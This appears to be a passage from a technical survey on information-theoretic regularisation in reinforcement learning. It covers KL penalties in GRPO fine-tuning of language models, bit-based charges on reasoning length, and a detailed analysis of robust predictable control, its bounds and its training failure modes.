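GRPO normally adds k3 to the loss. This penalises each token for its own departure from the default, but not for leading to later tokens that depart further. Subtracting k1 from the reward worked better. For the Qwen model at λ = 0.05, it improved scores by 6% on mathematics and 19% on other sciences, compared with k3 in the loss. For the Llama model, it improved them by 16% and 4%.

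Large training runs often use responses from a slightly outdated policy. In this setting, both stable options in the table prevented the instability that occurred without a penalty. Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the gap with unpenalised training.

They did not test k2, which is a biased estimator but has the correct gradient for each token's own divergence when samples come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that k2 was stable but k1 and k3 were not, although it studied diffusion models, which refine a response over several passes instead of writing it from left to right.

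### Forgetting and diversity

Developers often use the penalty to stop a model from losing abilities it had before fine-tuning, but the evidence that this works is limited. A low KL divergence limits changes only on the training prompts, so a model that stays close to its default on mathematics problems could still change its answers to other questions. When Shah and colleagues tested their maths-trained Qwen models on college physics, chemistry and biology, larger values of λ gave worse results. These tests do not separate forgetting from the benefits of maths training, but they give no reason to expect that a stronger penalty is always safer.

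The theory is clearer for diversity. Reweighting by exp(r/λ) preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses with the same reward. If the default policy produces one correct proof nine times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. The penalty therefore prevents a further loss of variety at the optimum, but doesn't correct an existing imbalance.

Training may not reach that optimum. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a small model to find paths through graphs with several valid routes. GRPO with a KL penalty still explored relatively few kinds of route, and adding a reward for diversity helped significantly. Self-distillation, where the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution, explored even fewer. In a simpler test with two equally good groups of actions, GRPO found both whenever λ was above zero, while self-distillation settled on one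 at every λ.

### Charging for reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps, or trace, before they answer. Developers often shorten traces with a flat charge per token, which makes a crucial step as expensive as a redundant remark. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, charge for bits instead. The cost of a trace Z is

C(Z) = Σₜ −log Q(zₜ|z₍<t₎),

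where Q is a frozen language model that does not see the prompt. Predictable tokens cost little and surprising ones cost more. A flat charge is the special case in which Q gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each one then costs 17.2 bits.

The formula comes from an information bottleneck. The answer Y can depend directly on the prompt X, so the trace Z needs to add only what the prompt does not make obvious. The objective therefore rewards I(Z;Y|X), the information the trace adds about the answer, and penalises I(X;Z), the information the trace carries about the prompt. The usual variational bound on I(X;Z) is the expected code length under Q minus the policy's entropy. Massoli and colleagues put only the code length in the reward and leave the entropy to the training algorithm. As a result, even a policy identical to Q is penalised for every bit of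 its trace, which is why the penalty shortens traces. A KL penalty towards Q would be zero on average for that policy.

The trained models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For one of the smaller models, a mild charge raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 44.8% to 46.3% and shortened traces by 24%. A public model trained with a length penalty had much shorter traces but scored only 39.7%.

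In the best test, which compares the two kinds of charge at nearly equal trace length, the charge in bits gave average accuracy 1.6 to 3.9 percentage points higher than the flat charge. It also reduced redundant phrases by 38% to 50% per token compared with the most accurate model trained with a flat charge, so it changed what the model wrote as well as how much. The charge in bits removed some repeated checks too, which leaves an overseer less to read. The method depends on the quality of Q, because a weak Q makes all tokens look similarly surprising, which makes the charge flat again. A Q from another model family may also penalise harmless differences in how the two models split text into tokens.

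*I2B-LPO* (Deng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "information bottleneck" differently. It generates branching traces and scores them with a formula derived from the bottleneck, using the policy's own token probabilities and entropy. It therefore has no frozen default and no penalty for departing from one. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 81.5% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 54.4% for GRPO. Its responses grew from 661 to 1,080 tokens, but were still shorter than the 1,802 tokens of a model trained with an entropy bonus.

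## Robust predictable control: paying only for what was not predicted

Robust predictable control (RPC), a method from Eysenbach and colleagues, penalizes the agent only for the part of each new representation that its latent dynamics model failed to predict. This removes most of the repeated penalties that a fixed prior imposes.

### From a budget to a reward

RPC has three trained parts. The encoder φ(zₜ|sₜ) samples a representation conditional on the current observation. The policy π(aₜ|zₜ) takes only that representation as input. The model m(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ) predicts the next representation before the next observation arrives.

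Write S for the whole sequence of observations in an episode and Z for the whole sequence of representations. Eysenbach and colleagues start from a budget on the information between the two:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] subject to I(S;Z) ≤ C.

Earlier bottleneck agents limited the information in each observation separately. The variational bound works for sequences too, with any distribution m over sequences of representations:

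I(S;Z) ≤ E[log p(Z|S) − log m(Z)].

RPC builds m as a chain, m(z₁)·m(z₂|z₁,a₁)·m(z₃|z₂,a₂)⋯, in which only the first factor is a standard Gaussian, because there is nothing yet to predict from. Using an independent standard Gaussian at every step would give the fixed prior again. Eysenbach and colleagues write the encoder's distribution p(Z|S) as the product of the φ(zₜ|sₜ). This factorization determines what the budget limits, and it is less straightforward than it looks because the agent's representations affect its later observations.

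Both terms are now logarithms of products, so their difference splits into one charge per step:

cₜ₊₁ = log φ(zₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁) − log m(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ).

Discounting the charges at the same rate as the rewards and putting a price λ on the budget gives the reward that RPC maximises:

r̃ₜ = rₜ + λ[log m(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ) − log φ(zₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁)].

The paper's constraint formula pairs φ at step t with the prediction for step t + 1, while its reward formula uses t + 1 for both. Over a long episode, the two formulas sum nearly the same terms. But only the reward formula compares two densities of the same representation, so only it averages to a KL divergence at each step.

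The charge for zₜ₊₁ is part of the reward for aₜ, so Q includes the later charges an action causes by making the future harder to predict. Unpredictability adds to the charge only if it reaches the representation. Clouds drifting at random over the road, for example, add nothing if the encoder leaves them out.

The information penalty is lowest when the encoder outputs the same distribution for every input, because the model can then predict that output perfectly. The encoder carries information only because the policy needs some of it to earn reward.

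### What the prediction saves

Suppose the encoder signals that the lead car is cruising with N(1, 0.1²). Against the fixed prior N(0,1) this costs 3.3 bits. If the car was already cruising, the model might have predicted N(0.95, 0.2²), and the cost becomes

ln(0.2/0.1) + (0.1² + 0.05²)/(2×0.2²) − ½ ≈ 0.35 nats,

or 0.5 bits. The prediction saves 2.8 bits, and the policy still receives exactly the same signal. This is useful because the policy has no memory. Everything it needs for the current action must be in the current representation, including facts that haven't changed for a long time, and the refund lets the encoder repeat them cheaply.

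A confident prediction can also lead to a large charge when it is wrong. If the lead car starts to slow and the encoder outputs N(−1, 0.1²), the same prediction results in a charge of 69 bits. A model that allows for occasional surprises has to predict a wider distribution, which slightly raises the charge on ordinary steps.

The lead car in the earlier example switched between cruising and slowing on one step in a hundred, so its changes carry only 0.08 bits of new information per step. With the encoder's signals at +1 and −1, the best single Gaussian prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the average charge is 1.16 bits. That is about a third of the charge under the fixed prior, but still fourteen times the new information in the signal. As with the steering default at a junction, the excess comes from using a single Gaussian. A distribution with a tall peak at the current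 state and a tiny one at the other would reduce the charge to 0.08 bits. RPC's encoder and model both output Gaussians, so its bit counts can be well above the information the agent uses.

The model also predicts each step from only the one before. For example, if a traffic light turns red every fourth step and the agent observes only its colour, seeing green isn't enough to predict whether red comes next. Even the best possible one-step prediction leaves an average of 0.69 bits of uncertainty per step, while a prediction based on the last few colours would leave none.

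### The link to bits-back coding

Eysenbach and colleagues compare the refund to bits-back coding, an idea that Hinton and van Camp used in 1993 to measure the description length of a neural network's weights. Frey and Hinton developed the idea into a practical data compression method in 1997.

Suppose a sender must transmit a number z, and any draw from a distribution φ will do. Instead of tossing coins to make the draw, the sender uses the digits of some other message that is also waiting to go out. Sending z with a code built for m takes −log m(z) bits. Once the receiver has z and can work out which φ the sender used, the receiver can also work out which digits produced that draw. The −log φ(z) bits of the other message have then travelled for nothing. The net price of z is

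−log m(z) − (−log φ(z)) = log φ(z) − log m(z),

which is the RPC charge. (For a continuous z, both code lengths depend on how finely the sender rounds it, and the rounding cancels in the difference.)

The paper charges the agent log φ for the bits in the observation and subtracts log m for the bits it predicted. The coding scheme reverses these roles, charging for the code built from the prediction and subtracting the randomness of the draw. The difference is the same, but the coding version explains more clearly why the agent is charged for few bits when its representation is noisy. When many values of z would do equally well, most of the bits that pick out one of them are not about the observation.

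The analogy with bits-back coding does not give a working scheme for control. In bits-back coding, the receiver recovers the borrowed digits by reconstructing φ, which requires the original data. RPC's policy never sees the observation, so it couldn't do this. λ is therefore best read as a penalty on an ideal amount of information, not on the traffic over any actual link between camera and controller.

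### The best encoder for a given price

For a fixed model and fixed Q values, the encoder's problem has a familiar shape. Let Q(s,z) be the average of Q(s,a) over the actions that the policy takes after seeing z. The encoder should maximise the average of Q(s,z) less λ times the log ratio of φ to m, and the argument that gave the reweighted default policy now gives

φ\*(zₜ|sₜ) ∝ m(zₜ|zₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)·exp(Q(sₜ,zₜ)/λ).

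Eysenbach and colleagues derive this formula without the λ, which amounts to setting λ to 1 per nat. The best encoder starts with the prediction and moves probability towards representations that lead to better actions.

Suppose the prediction is again N(0.95, 0.2²), and Q is highest at z = 1 and falls by 3.75(z − 1)² on either side. At λ = 0.1 per nat, the best encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.10, and uses 0.48 bits. Doubling λ moves the mean only to 0.98, but widens the standard deviation to 0.13 and halves the information to 0.24 bits. As λ grows without limit, the encoder's output approaches the prediction itself, and the agent acts as though it received no new observations.

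The formula depends on the previous representation and action, which determine the prediction, but RPC's encoder receives only the current observation. It must therefore output the same distribution for every history that could have led to that observation. The best it can do is replace log m in the formula with its average over those histories. If the model predicted 0 half the time and 1 the other half, both with standard deviation 0.2, and Q favoured neither, the best single distribution would be N(0.5, 0.2²). This would use 4.5 bits whichever prediction had been made, while an encoder with access to the history could match each prediction and use none. The objective therefore favours representations that the model predicts in the same way from different histories, though RPC cannot always learn them.

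Eysenbach and colleagues also suggest treating z as the action. The encoder is then the policy, the old policy becomes part of the environment, and −log φ is an entropy bonus. The prior m becomes a default policy like the one Galashov and colleagues train, except that it lacks the newest observation rather than the goal. It can learn how one representation tends to follow another, but it cannot copy the encoder, because it must predict z before the observation arrives.

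If the policy uses z directly as the action and m is uniform, the charge reduces to the entropy term of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Eysenbach and colleagues infer that some of the observed benefits of maximum-entropy methods may come from compression. This is consistent with the algebra but doesn't follow from it. Under a uniform prior, part of the charge falls on fixed habits, so part of the effect may have another source.

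### What the charge really limits

The derivation began with a limit on I(S;Z), but the summed charge does not bound I(S;Z) once actions affect the world.

Suppose a robot moves along a line, and its encoder ignores the observation and draws z from N(0,1) at every step. The model predicts N(0,1), so every charge is zero. The policy steps right if z is positive and left otherwise, so each new position reveals the sign of the previous z. After 1,000 steps, the positions have revealed 999 signs, so I(S;Z) is 999 bits even though the total charge is 0.

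The failure comes from replacing p(Z|S) with the product of the φ(zₜ|sₜ). The encoder gives positive and negative values of zₜ the same probability. But S includes the robot's later positions, and the next position reveals the sign of zₜ, so the true density p(zₜ|S) at the value that occurred is twice the encoder's. This factor of two is one bit, which the product leaves out at each step.

Communication theorists met the same problem in channels with feedback, where the sender learns what the receiver got. *Finite State Channels With Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback* (Permuter, Weissman and Goldsmith, 2009) gives an example that matches the robot almost exactly. Its channel outputs a random bit whatever the sender transmits, so it can't carry a message. Yet if the sender always transmits the previous output, the mutual information between inputs and outputs approaches 1 bit per use.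 Mutual information is symmetric, so it counts the dependence of inputs on earlier outputs even though the inputs have no effect on the outputs.

Massey introduced the measure they use instead in 1990, building on earlier work by Marko. Write Sᵗ for the observations up to and including step t, and Zᵗ for the representations up to that step. The chain rule splits ordinary mutual information into

I(S;Z) = Σₜ I(S; Zₜ | Zᵗ⁻¹),

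where S still includes observations from after step t. Massey's directed information leaves those out:

I(S→Z) = Σₜ I(Sᵗ; Zₜ | Zᵗ⁻¹).

For the random robot, no representation depends on anything the robot has observed so far, so the directed information is zero. All 999 bits flow the other way, from representations to later positions. This split follows exactly from a conservation law of Massey's that Permuter and colleagues extend. Under this law, mutual information is the sum of the directed information in the two directions.

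RPC's charge can be sorted out in the same way. Its expected value at step t is

I(Sᵗ; Zₜ | Zᵗ⁻¹,Aᵗ⁻¹) + E[KL(p(zₜ|Zᵗ⁻¹,Aᵗ⁻¹)‖m(zₜ|zₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁))],

where Aᵗ⁻¹ stands for the actions before step t. The first term is the news in the current representation for someone who knows all the past representations and actions. The second is the penalty for imperfect prediction, and includes the cost of the Gaussian shape and the one-step memory. Ignoring the discount, the first terms add up to the directed information from the observations to the representations and actions together, so the total charge is an upper bound on that quantity.

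New information has to be measured relative to the actions as well as the past representations. Suppose a policy picks left or right by a fair coin toss, and the encoder then encodes which way the agent moved. The model receives the action as input, so it can predict the new representation, and the charge is nearly zero. An observer who saw only the past representations would get one bit of new information from each new one.

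This flaw affects the paper's stated budget but not the quantity its algorithm penalises. Enforcing a limit on I(S;Z) would penalise an agent for visibly affecting the world, because those effects carry information about its representations. At a limit of zero, its observations could not depend on its representations, which would rule out nearly any useful action. Directed information is much closer to the intended quantity, the amount of information the agent takes from its observations in order to act.

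The random robot also shows that "predictable" is ambiguous. RPC counts the robot as perfectly predictable because the model predicts the distribution of the next representation perfectly, even though nobody could guess the robot's next step more accurately than by tossing a coin.

### Transfer entropy in decision problems

*Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund, 2017) adds λ times the transfer entropy from states to actions to the objective that the agent minimises. Transfer entropy is directed information with a limited memory of past actions. The charge at each step is the information that the action carries about the state, given the last n actions. At n = 0 this is the state–action charge from the agent's average behaviour, and with unlimited memory it becomes the directed information from states to actions.

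They show that the best policy needs only the current state and the last n actions, and has the form

π(aₜ|sₜ, last n actions) ∝ p(aₜ|last n actions)·exp(−cost to come/λ).

This has the same form as RPC's optimal encoder, with actions in place of representations. It starts with a prediction from the past and corrects it for the current state. Tanaka and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed policy, conditioning the charge on more past actions can only lower it, just as a better memory would lower the charge in RPC.

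A maze example shows that reducing the charge for predictable instructions can change which route is best, as well as the size of the charge. Bob knows the maze and sends directions to Alice, who follows them about 80% of the time. He is charged for the information he uses about her position. One route is short but passes several dead ends, so Bob must track her closely. The other is long and simple. With λ = 1, 55 time steps and a charge that ignores earlier instructions, Bob chooses the short route. Raising λ to 10 makes him choose the long one. But if the charge at λ = 10 takes the previous instruction into account, and Bob's policy can use it too, he returns to the short route.

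A smaller example shows why an agent that trains its policy and its predictions together may not find the best solution. The first state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent loses 1 if its action doesn't match it. The action becomes the next state, which the agent must also match. When each nat of information adds 1 to the loss (λ = 1), the best policy that treats 0 and 1 alike has a total loss of 0.76. Always choosing 0 has a total loss of only 0.5, because the agent is wrong half the time on the first step but makes the second state predictable, so it needs no information to match it. Always choosing 1 is just as good. Tanaka and colleagues find two separate local minima in this problem, and a saddle point between them where their algorithm can also stop. The policy the agent ends up with depends on where the algorithm starts.

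Their method extends Blahut and Arimoto's alternating updates to many time steps, and they prove that it converges to a stationary point of this kind. It requires a finite number of states and actions, and the computation grows exponentially with the length of the memory. With the five instructions in the maze, each extra instruction remembered multiplies the computation by five. RPC instead summarises the past with a learned representation, so it can handle cameras and robot joints, but the convergence proof no longer applies.

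Tanaka and colleagues also connect the charge to real communication. They consider an encoder next to the sensors that sends bits to the policy over a noiseless digital link, and prove that the number of bits sent is at least the directed information from states to actions. One inequality in the proof also applies to RPC: the directed information from observations to actions is at most the part of the charge that measures new information. If the undiscounted charge totals 300 bits, the observations can therefore contribute at most 300 bits to the actions, however the encoder represents them. Whether a link can always reach the lower bound on the bits sent is still an open question in general, but for linear systems with Gaussian noise, the gap is at most a small constant.

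### Guarantees for acting without observations

Since m predicts the next representation, an agent can in principle act without new observations. It draws an action from π(a|z), uses m to generate the next z, draws another action, and so on. This is the open-loop policy, while the reactive policy uses the encoder at every step. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the representation as a compact code for a sequence of open-loop actions, and two of the paper's three lemmas concern how well such a sequence performs.

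Let C be the limit on the discounted total charge, in nats, and let R_max be the highest possible return. The more direct lemma bounds the loss from not looking:

open-loop return ≥ reactive return − R_max·√(C/2).

The proof takes the two policies' distributions over whole trajectories. The environment and the action head are the same in both, so they cancel in the log ratio, and the KL divergence that remains is the total charge. Pinsker's inequality then limits how far apart the expected returns can be. (The proof adds up charges without a discount, whereas C limits a discounted sum. The result survives if rewards are nonnegative and R_max stands for the largest reward in a single step divided by 1 − γ.)

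With nonnegative rewards, no policy can lose more than R_max, so the lemma's bound is informative only when C is below 2 nats for the whole episode. At γ = 0.99, a constant charge per observation adds up to a hundred times as much per episode, so the threshold is 0.02 nats, or 0.03 bits, per observation, as the paper's appendix also calculates. One of the main experiments used 0.3 bits per observation, or about 21 nats per episode, which gives a bound of 3.2 times R_max. Guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of R_max would require a charge of no more than 0.0003 bits per observation, a thousandth of that used in the experiment.

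A sharper inequality, due to Bretagnolle and Huber, replaces √(C/2) with √(1 − e^(−C)), which is always below 1. When C is 21 nats, the guaranteed return is still less than a billionth of R_max, even if the reactive policy is perfect.

The other lemma gives a lower bound on the open-loop return itself. For positive rewards,

open-loop return ≥ (γ/(1 − γ))·exp(x/γ),

where x is the reactive policy's expected discounted sum of (1 − γ)log rₜ, less its expected discounted charge. Maximising x therefore raises a floor under the open-loop return. But x contains the logarithm of the reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, and RPC normally trains on the reward itself with an adjustable price. So the lemma supports a relative of the method, and the requirement of positive rewards excludes tasks with a penalty for crashing unless the designer shifts the rewards first.

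This bound never becomes meaningless in the way the first one does, but it shrinks very fast as the policy uses more bits. Suppose the reward is always 1 and γ = 0.99, so every policy earns a return of 99. The lemma guarantees a return of 89.6 at 0.001 nats per observation, but less than a ten-millionth at 0.3 bits (about 0.21 nats).

Both lemmas are this weak because they credit the open-loop policy only for reproducing what the reactive policy would have done. If the unpredicted events amount to 21 nats, the open-loop policy has almost no chance of guessing them all. Many tasks can be done without guessing every event correctly. For example, a robot that misjudges one footfall may still keep running. The lemmas do not account for this, so the evidence that RPC copes well with missing observations has to come from experiments.

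### Guarantees for new environments

The remaining lemma concerns generalisation. It treats a random environment as a mixture of deterministic ones, each determined by a string of b random bits that settles every chance event in advance. The claim is that a policy's return in one such environment differs from its average return over all of them by more than ε with probability at most

(C + 1)/(2bε² − 1).

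This guarantee cannot hold as stated. It would mean that a policy that uses few bits does about equally well in nearly every version of its environment. Suppose the string has 1,000 bits and the first bit alone determines whether the return is 1 or 0, whatever the agent does. A policy that ignores its observations has C = 0 and an average return of ½, but its return in each environment is 0 or 1, which differs from the average by ½. For ε = 0.4, the formula gives such a gap a probability of at most 0.3%, but the actual probability is 100%. Adding more unused bits to the string would make the bound given by the formula even tighter.

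Eysenbach and colleagues describe the proof as a direct application of a 2018 theorem by Bassily and others. That theorem limits the gap between a supervised learning model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. Its numerator includes the information the learned model contains about the training examples, and its denominator includes the number of independent examples. For the theorem to apply to RPC, b would have to count independently sampled training environments, and C would have to measure how much the trained policy has stored about them. RPC's charge instead measures how much information flows from observations while the agent acts, which can be small even if the policy has memorised its training environments, as in the earlier Coinrun example.

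## Training the policy and its latent dynamics model together

Robust predictable control (RPC) calculates its information penalty using an encoder and a latent dynamics model that are still being trained. Eysenbach and colleagues built RPC on soft actor-critic, which stores past transitions in a replay buffer and reuses them many times. The buffer holds the environment's rewards without the penalty, so the algorithm can recompute the penalty with the current networks and the current λ each time it reuses a transition.

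### One training step

1. Sample a batch of transitions (sₜ, aₜ, rₜ, sₜ₊₁) from the buffer.
2. Compute the information cost cₜ₊₁. For this, the encoder draws zₜ from sₜ and zₜ₊₁ from sₜ₊₁, and the model predicts zₜ₊₁ from zₜ and aₜ.
3. Adjust the reward to r̃ₜ = rₜ − λcₜ₊₁.
4. Move Q(sₜ,aₜ) towards r̃ₜ + γQ(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁), where the current policy chooses aₜ₊₁.
5. Update the encoder, the model and the policy with one gradient step on a shared objective.
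6. Raise λ if the average cost in the batch exceeds the budget C, and lower it otherwise.

Suppose the trailing car receives a reward of 1 per step and λ is 0.1 per bit. While the lead car cruises as predicted, the trailing car uses 0.5 bits per step, so its net reward is 0.95. When the lead car slows unexpectedly, it uses 69 bits, as in the earlier example, and its net reward is −5.9. The Q function averages over both kinds of step, so it assigns a lower value to any action that leaves the car needing to track unpredictable traffic.

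The objective in step 5, which the agent maximises, is the average of

Q(sₜ,aₜ) + λ[log m(zₜ|zₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) − log φ(zₜ|sₜ)],

with zₜ drawn from the encoder and aₜ from the policy. The charge for zₜ is part of the reward for the previous action, so Q(sₜ,aₜ) leaves it out and the objective has to add it separately.

### What each gradient does

The model appears only in log m, so its gradient makes it better at predicting the next representation. This gradient does not include the reward, so it does not favor optimistic predictions.

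The policy learns only from Q. The action aₜ₋₁ in the formula comes from the buffer, so the bracketed charge has no gradient with respect to the policy. The policy learns to avoid unpredictable situations because Q includes later charges.

The Q term trains the encoder to produce representations that lead to better actions, while the charge moves the encoder's output towards the model's prediction. Because zₜ₋₁ also comes from the encoder, the charge favours representations from which the model can predict the next one.

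With Gaussian outputs, the charge contains the term (μ − ν)²/(2τ²) for each coordinate, where μ is the encoder's mean, ν is the predicted mean and τ is the predicted standard deviation. The term's gradients with respect to μ and ν are equal in size and opposite in sign, so it pulls the two means towards each other equally. The gap can therefore close because the model has improved or because the encoder's output has become easier to predict. The second effect is useful when the encoder drops irrelevant detail, but it also causes several of the failures below.

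The Q function receives the full state, although the policy receives only z. This is allowed because the budget applies to the information that affects actions. The Q function helps set the networks' weights during training but plays no part in choosing actions afterwards, so it cannot give the policy any information about the current observation. Full access also makes the Q function easier to learn, because two states with the same representation can have very different futures, and a Q function given only z would have to average over them.

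RPC can train on separate transitions in any order, because each charge involves only two neighbouring representations, the policy has no memory, and Q estimates the value of everything that happens later. It therefore does not need backpropagation through time, the usual way to train networks with memory, which sends gradients back through a long sequence of steps. Training also doesn't require sampling representations from the model, since the charge depends only on the probability density the model assigns to a representation the encoder has produced.

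### How λ finds its level

The algorithm adjusts log λ, which keeps λ positive, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003. While the cost stays above the budget, Adam's steps are roughly the size of the learning rate, so λ grows by about 0.03% per update. Starting from one millionth, λ takes about 31,000 updates to reach 0.01 and 46,000 to reach 1. If the agent makes one update per training step, both are a small part of the 3 million steps in the main experiments.

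The penalty on information is thus almost zero at first and grows once the agent has begun to learn the task. Lu and colleagues set a similar schedule by hand, starting without a penalty and raising it gradually.

The average cost in step 6 comes from the replay buffer, which mixes states that many earlier policies visited, so it can differ from the cost of running the current policy. Eysenbach and colleagues report confirming by visual inspection that their agents met the budget.

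### Returns at equal bitrates

The main comparison covered six tasks with five random seeds each. Four tasks came from the OpenAI Gym benchmark, and in the other two the agent observed images. RPC was compared with three other agents. The first was a bottleneck agent with a fixed Gaussian prior and an information penalty only in the loss, as in Igl and colleagues' method. The second also put the penalty in the reward, as Lu and colleagues did. The third was a recurrent bottleneck agent, which ran only on the four Gym tasks because of its computing needs.

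RPC had the highest return at a given bitrate on almost all tasks, especially at low bitrates. On the Walker task at 0.3 bits per observation, its return was 3,562, compared with 1,978 for the recurrent agent and about 530 for both agents with a fixed prior and no memory.

Under a fixed prior, adding the charge to the reward made almost no difference on Walker. That fits the earlier argument that a fixed prior gives an agent no reason to seek out predictable observations. But the comparison lacks an agent with a learned prior and the charge only in its loss, so we can't tell how much of RPC's lead comes from a signal that needs fewer bits and how much from the policy steering towards predictable states.

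Signals with the same bitrate can also differ in quality. When the lead car was cruising, the same representation required 3.3 bits under the fixed prior and 0.5 bits with a prediction. At 0.3 bits per observation, RPC's policy can therefore receive a much clearer signal than its competitors. This is the method's purpose, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it measures how few bits an agent needs to get its information more than how well the agent copes with very little information.

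The recurrent agent's result is harder to interpret. In principle, its memory could serve the same purpose as RPC's model, and Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the agent did worse because recurrent networks are difficult to train. The agent learned from 20-step sequences, and RPC trained about 25% faster.

### A constant representation

A constant representation incurs no penalty, but it gives the policy no information about the state. In *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models*, Saanum, Dayan and Schulz (2024) point out that models trained on squared prediction error have the same trivial solution, since an encoder and a model that always output zero make no errors.

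In RPC, the Q term counteracts this collapse. If different states call for different actions, an encoder that distinguishes them raises Q, which improves the objective when the gain exceeds the added information penalty. A collapsed encoder also uses less information than the budget C allows, so λ, the penalty per bit, falls.

But a small λ does not help when Q gives the encoder no gradient. Adding information to z has no benefit if the policy has learned to ignore z, and the policy has no reason to start using z while it contains no information. The agent can get stuck in this state even when λ is very small. The risk is particularly high in tasks with sparse rewards, because all actions look about equally good until the agent first succeeds, and until then even a tiny penalty favours an empty representation.

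Raising λ slowly lets the encoder and policy become useful to each other before λ gets large. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) offers some support for this ordering, though its method is different and learns a representation of hidden conditions such as wind. The representations could collapse if they were pulled towards a fixed prior before the dynamics loss had separated the conditions. Without the pull, they could drift away from the prior, so the method phases it in.

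### Merged outcomes

A representation can also vary and still leave out a distinction that matters. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, give a short proof. Suppose two actions a₁ and a₂, taken from the same state, lead to visibly different outcomes, and the encoder gives both outcomes the same representation. A model can then predict this representation with no error. But nothing can recover the action from the representations before and after it. If a₁ occurs with probability p, the squared error of any attempt, averaged over the d coordinates of the action, is at least

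p(1 − p)·‖a₁ − a₂‖²/d.

For a car that accelerates (+1) half the time and brakes (−1) the other half, the minimum is 1, the same as for always guessing zero.

This suggests training an extra network to predict the action from two consecutive representations, and letting the gradient of its loss reach the encoder. Shi and colleagues tested this on models that learn from recorded trajectories and then plan. In Push-T, a block-pushing task, they rendered the same recordings in up to 24 visual styles. The extra loss raised success from 72.2% to 87.5% with one style, and from 9.1% to 77.2% with 24.

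The model that scored only 9.1% already had a penalty against collapse, so that kind of penalty is not enough by itself. Shuffling the action labels brought success back down to 9.4%, so the gain depended on the correct actions, not just on having an extra loss. The experiments did not directly measure whether the weaker models had merged outcomes. The remedy also transferred poorly to unseen styles, where success was 13.4% with it and 4.2% without.

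RPC is less prone to this failure. Shi and colleagues' planner ranks plans by the distance between representations, so it can't distinguish outcomes that the encoder has merged. RPC's Q function takes the full state as input, so it still gives a crash a lower value than a safe stop even if the encoder has merged them. Merging also reduces RPC's information penalty mainly when the model couldn't have predicted the outcomes. The model takes the previous action as input, so if zₜ already contains enough to predict each outcome, keeping the two apart adds almost nothing to the penalty.

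Only the Q term trains RPC's encoder to distinguish between outcomes, and only where the difference affects what the policy should do. This is what compression should achieve for an agent trained on one task, but it could be a problem if the agent later has to use the same representation for another task.

### Shrinking variances

A Gaussian density has no upper limit. If the encoder divides every coordinate by ten and the model scales its predictions in the same way, log m rises by 2.3 nats per coordinate, or 115 nats over the 50 coordinates of Eysenbach and colleagues' representation, although the model predicts no better than before. An agent rewarded for log m alone could increase its reward indefinitely by repeating this rescaling.

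Dividing the representation by ten raises both log φ and the latent dynamics model's log density by 2.3 nats per coordinate. The penalty is the difference between the two, so the agent can't reduce it by shrinking the representation.

Overconfident predictions, like the one behind the 69-bit charge, remain a danger. After a long run of accurate predictions, the model can reduce its charge a little by making τ smaller, which makes the charge for the next surprise much larger. RPC keeps every standard deviation between 0.1 and 10 and every mean between −30 and 30. An error across the whole range could still add 180,000 nats, but these clamps keep charges finite and make the common ones manageable.

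The clamps do little to enforce the budget, so λ has to do so almost alone. With means up to 30 and noise of at least 0.1, each of the 50 coordinates can carry about 7 bits per observation, whereas the experiments used budgets between 0.1 and 10 bits per observation.

### A target that moves

Every update to the encoder changes what the model has to predict, which changes the charges and therefore the Q values. The policy then visits new states, where the model has less data, so the encoder, model, Q values and policy all keep adjusting to one another.

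The shared objective makes endless chasing less likely. If λ were fixed and Q were exact, a step that improved one part would raise the same total that the other parts are trying to raise. *Mismatched No More* (2021) contrasts this kind of joint training with the more common approach of setting the model against the policy. In RPC, Q is only an estimate and λ moves, so the algorithm relies on standard tricks for stability. It computes the targets for Q with a separate copy of the network and uses the lower of two Q estimates. None of this guarantees the best solution, and Tanaka and colleagues found separate local minima even in a problem with two states. (A fixed compressor would remove the moving prior altogether.)

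Joint training can also converge too early. The model predicts unfamiliar states badly because it has little data on them, so the objective penalises those states heavily and the policy avoids them. The model then never gets the data it would need to lower the penalty. Only the environment's reward can lead the agent to those states, and the agent may not have found that reward yet. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the most informative states for exploration may be the hardest to compress. They suggest maximising information while the agent explores and minimising it only when optimising the policy.

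*Simplifying Model-based RL* (Ghugare, Bharadhwaj et al., 2022), which shares three authors with the RPC paper, presents a related method called Aligned Latent Models (ALM). Like RPC, ALM trains the encoder, model and policy to earn reward while keeping the model accurate, but it trains the policy on short sequences that the model generates. These sequences have no next observation to encode, so ALM estimates the log ratio with a classifier that distinguishes encoded representations from predicted ones. It also trains the model to match a separate copy of the encoder, which gives the model a steadier target.

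After 200,000 steps on a simplified humanoid task, ALM achieved a return of 5,306, against 501 for the most similar method with separate objectives. The two methods also differ in architecture, so the joint objective may not explain the whole gap. The ablations are more informative:

- Removing the term that keeps encoder and model consistent did the most damage.
- Removing the classifier term, which rewards the policy for staying where the model is accurate, made learning less stable, especially on two of the robots.
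- Removing the Q term from the encoder's objective had little effect.

The last result is surprising, since the Q term is RPC's main protection against collapse. But ALM has other protections. Its encoder's objective also includes predicted rewards, and its target encoder makes it harder for the encoder and the model to drift together towards a constant. Ghugare and colleagues suggest instead that overestimated Q values already encourage the exploration that the term was meant to add. The result doesn't establish whether RPC could do without its own Q term, because RPC doesn't predict rewards.

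### World models that leave the reward alone

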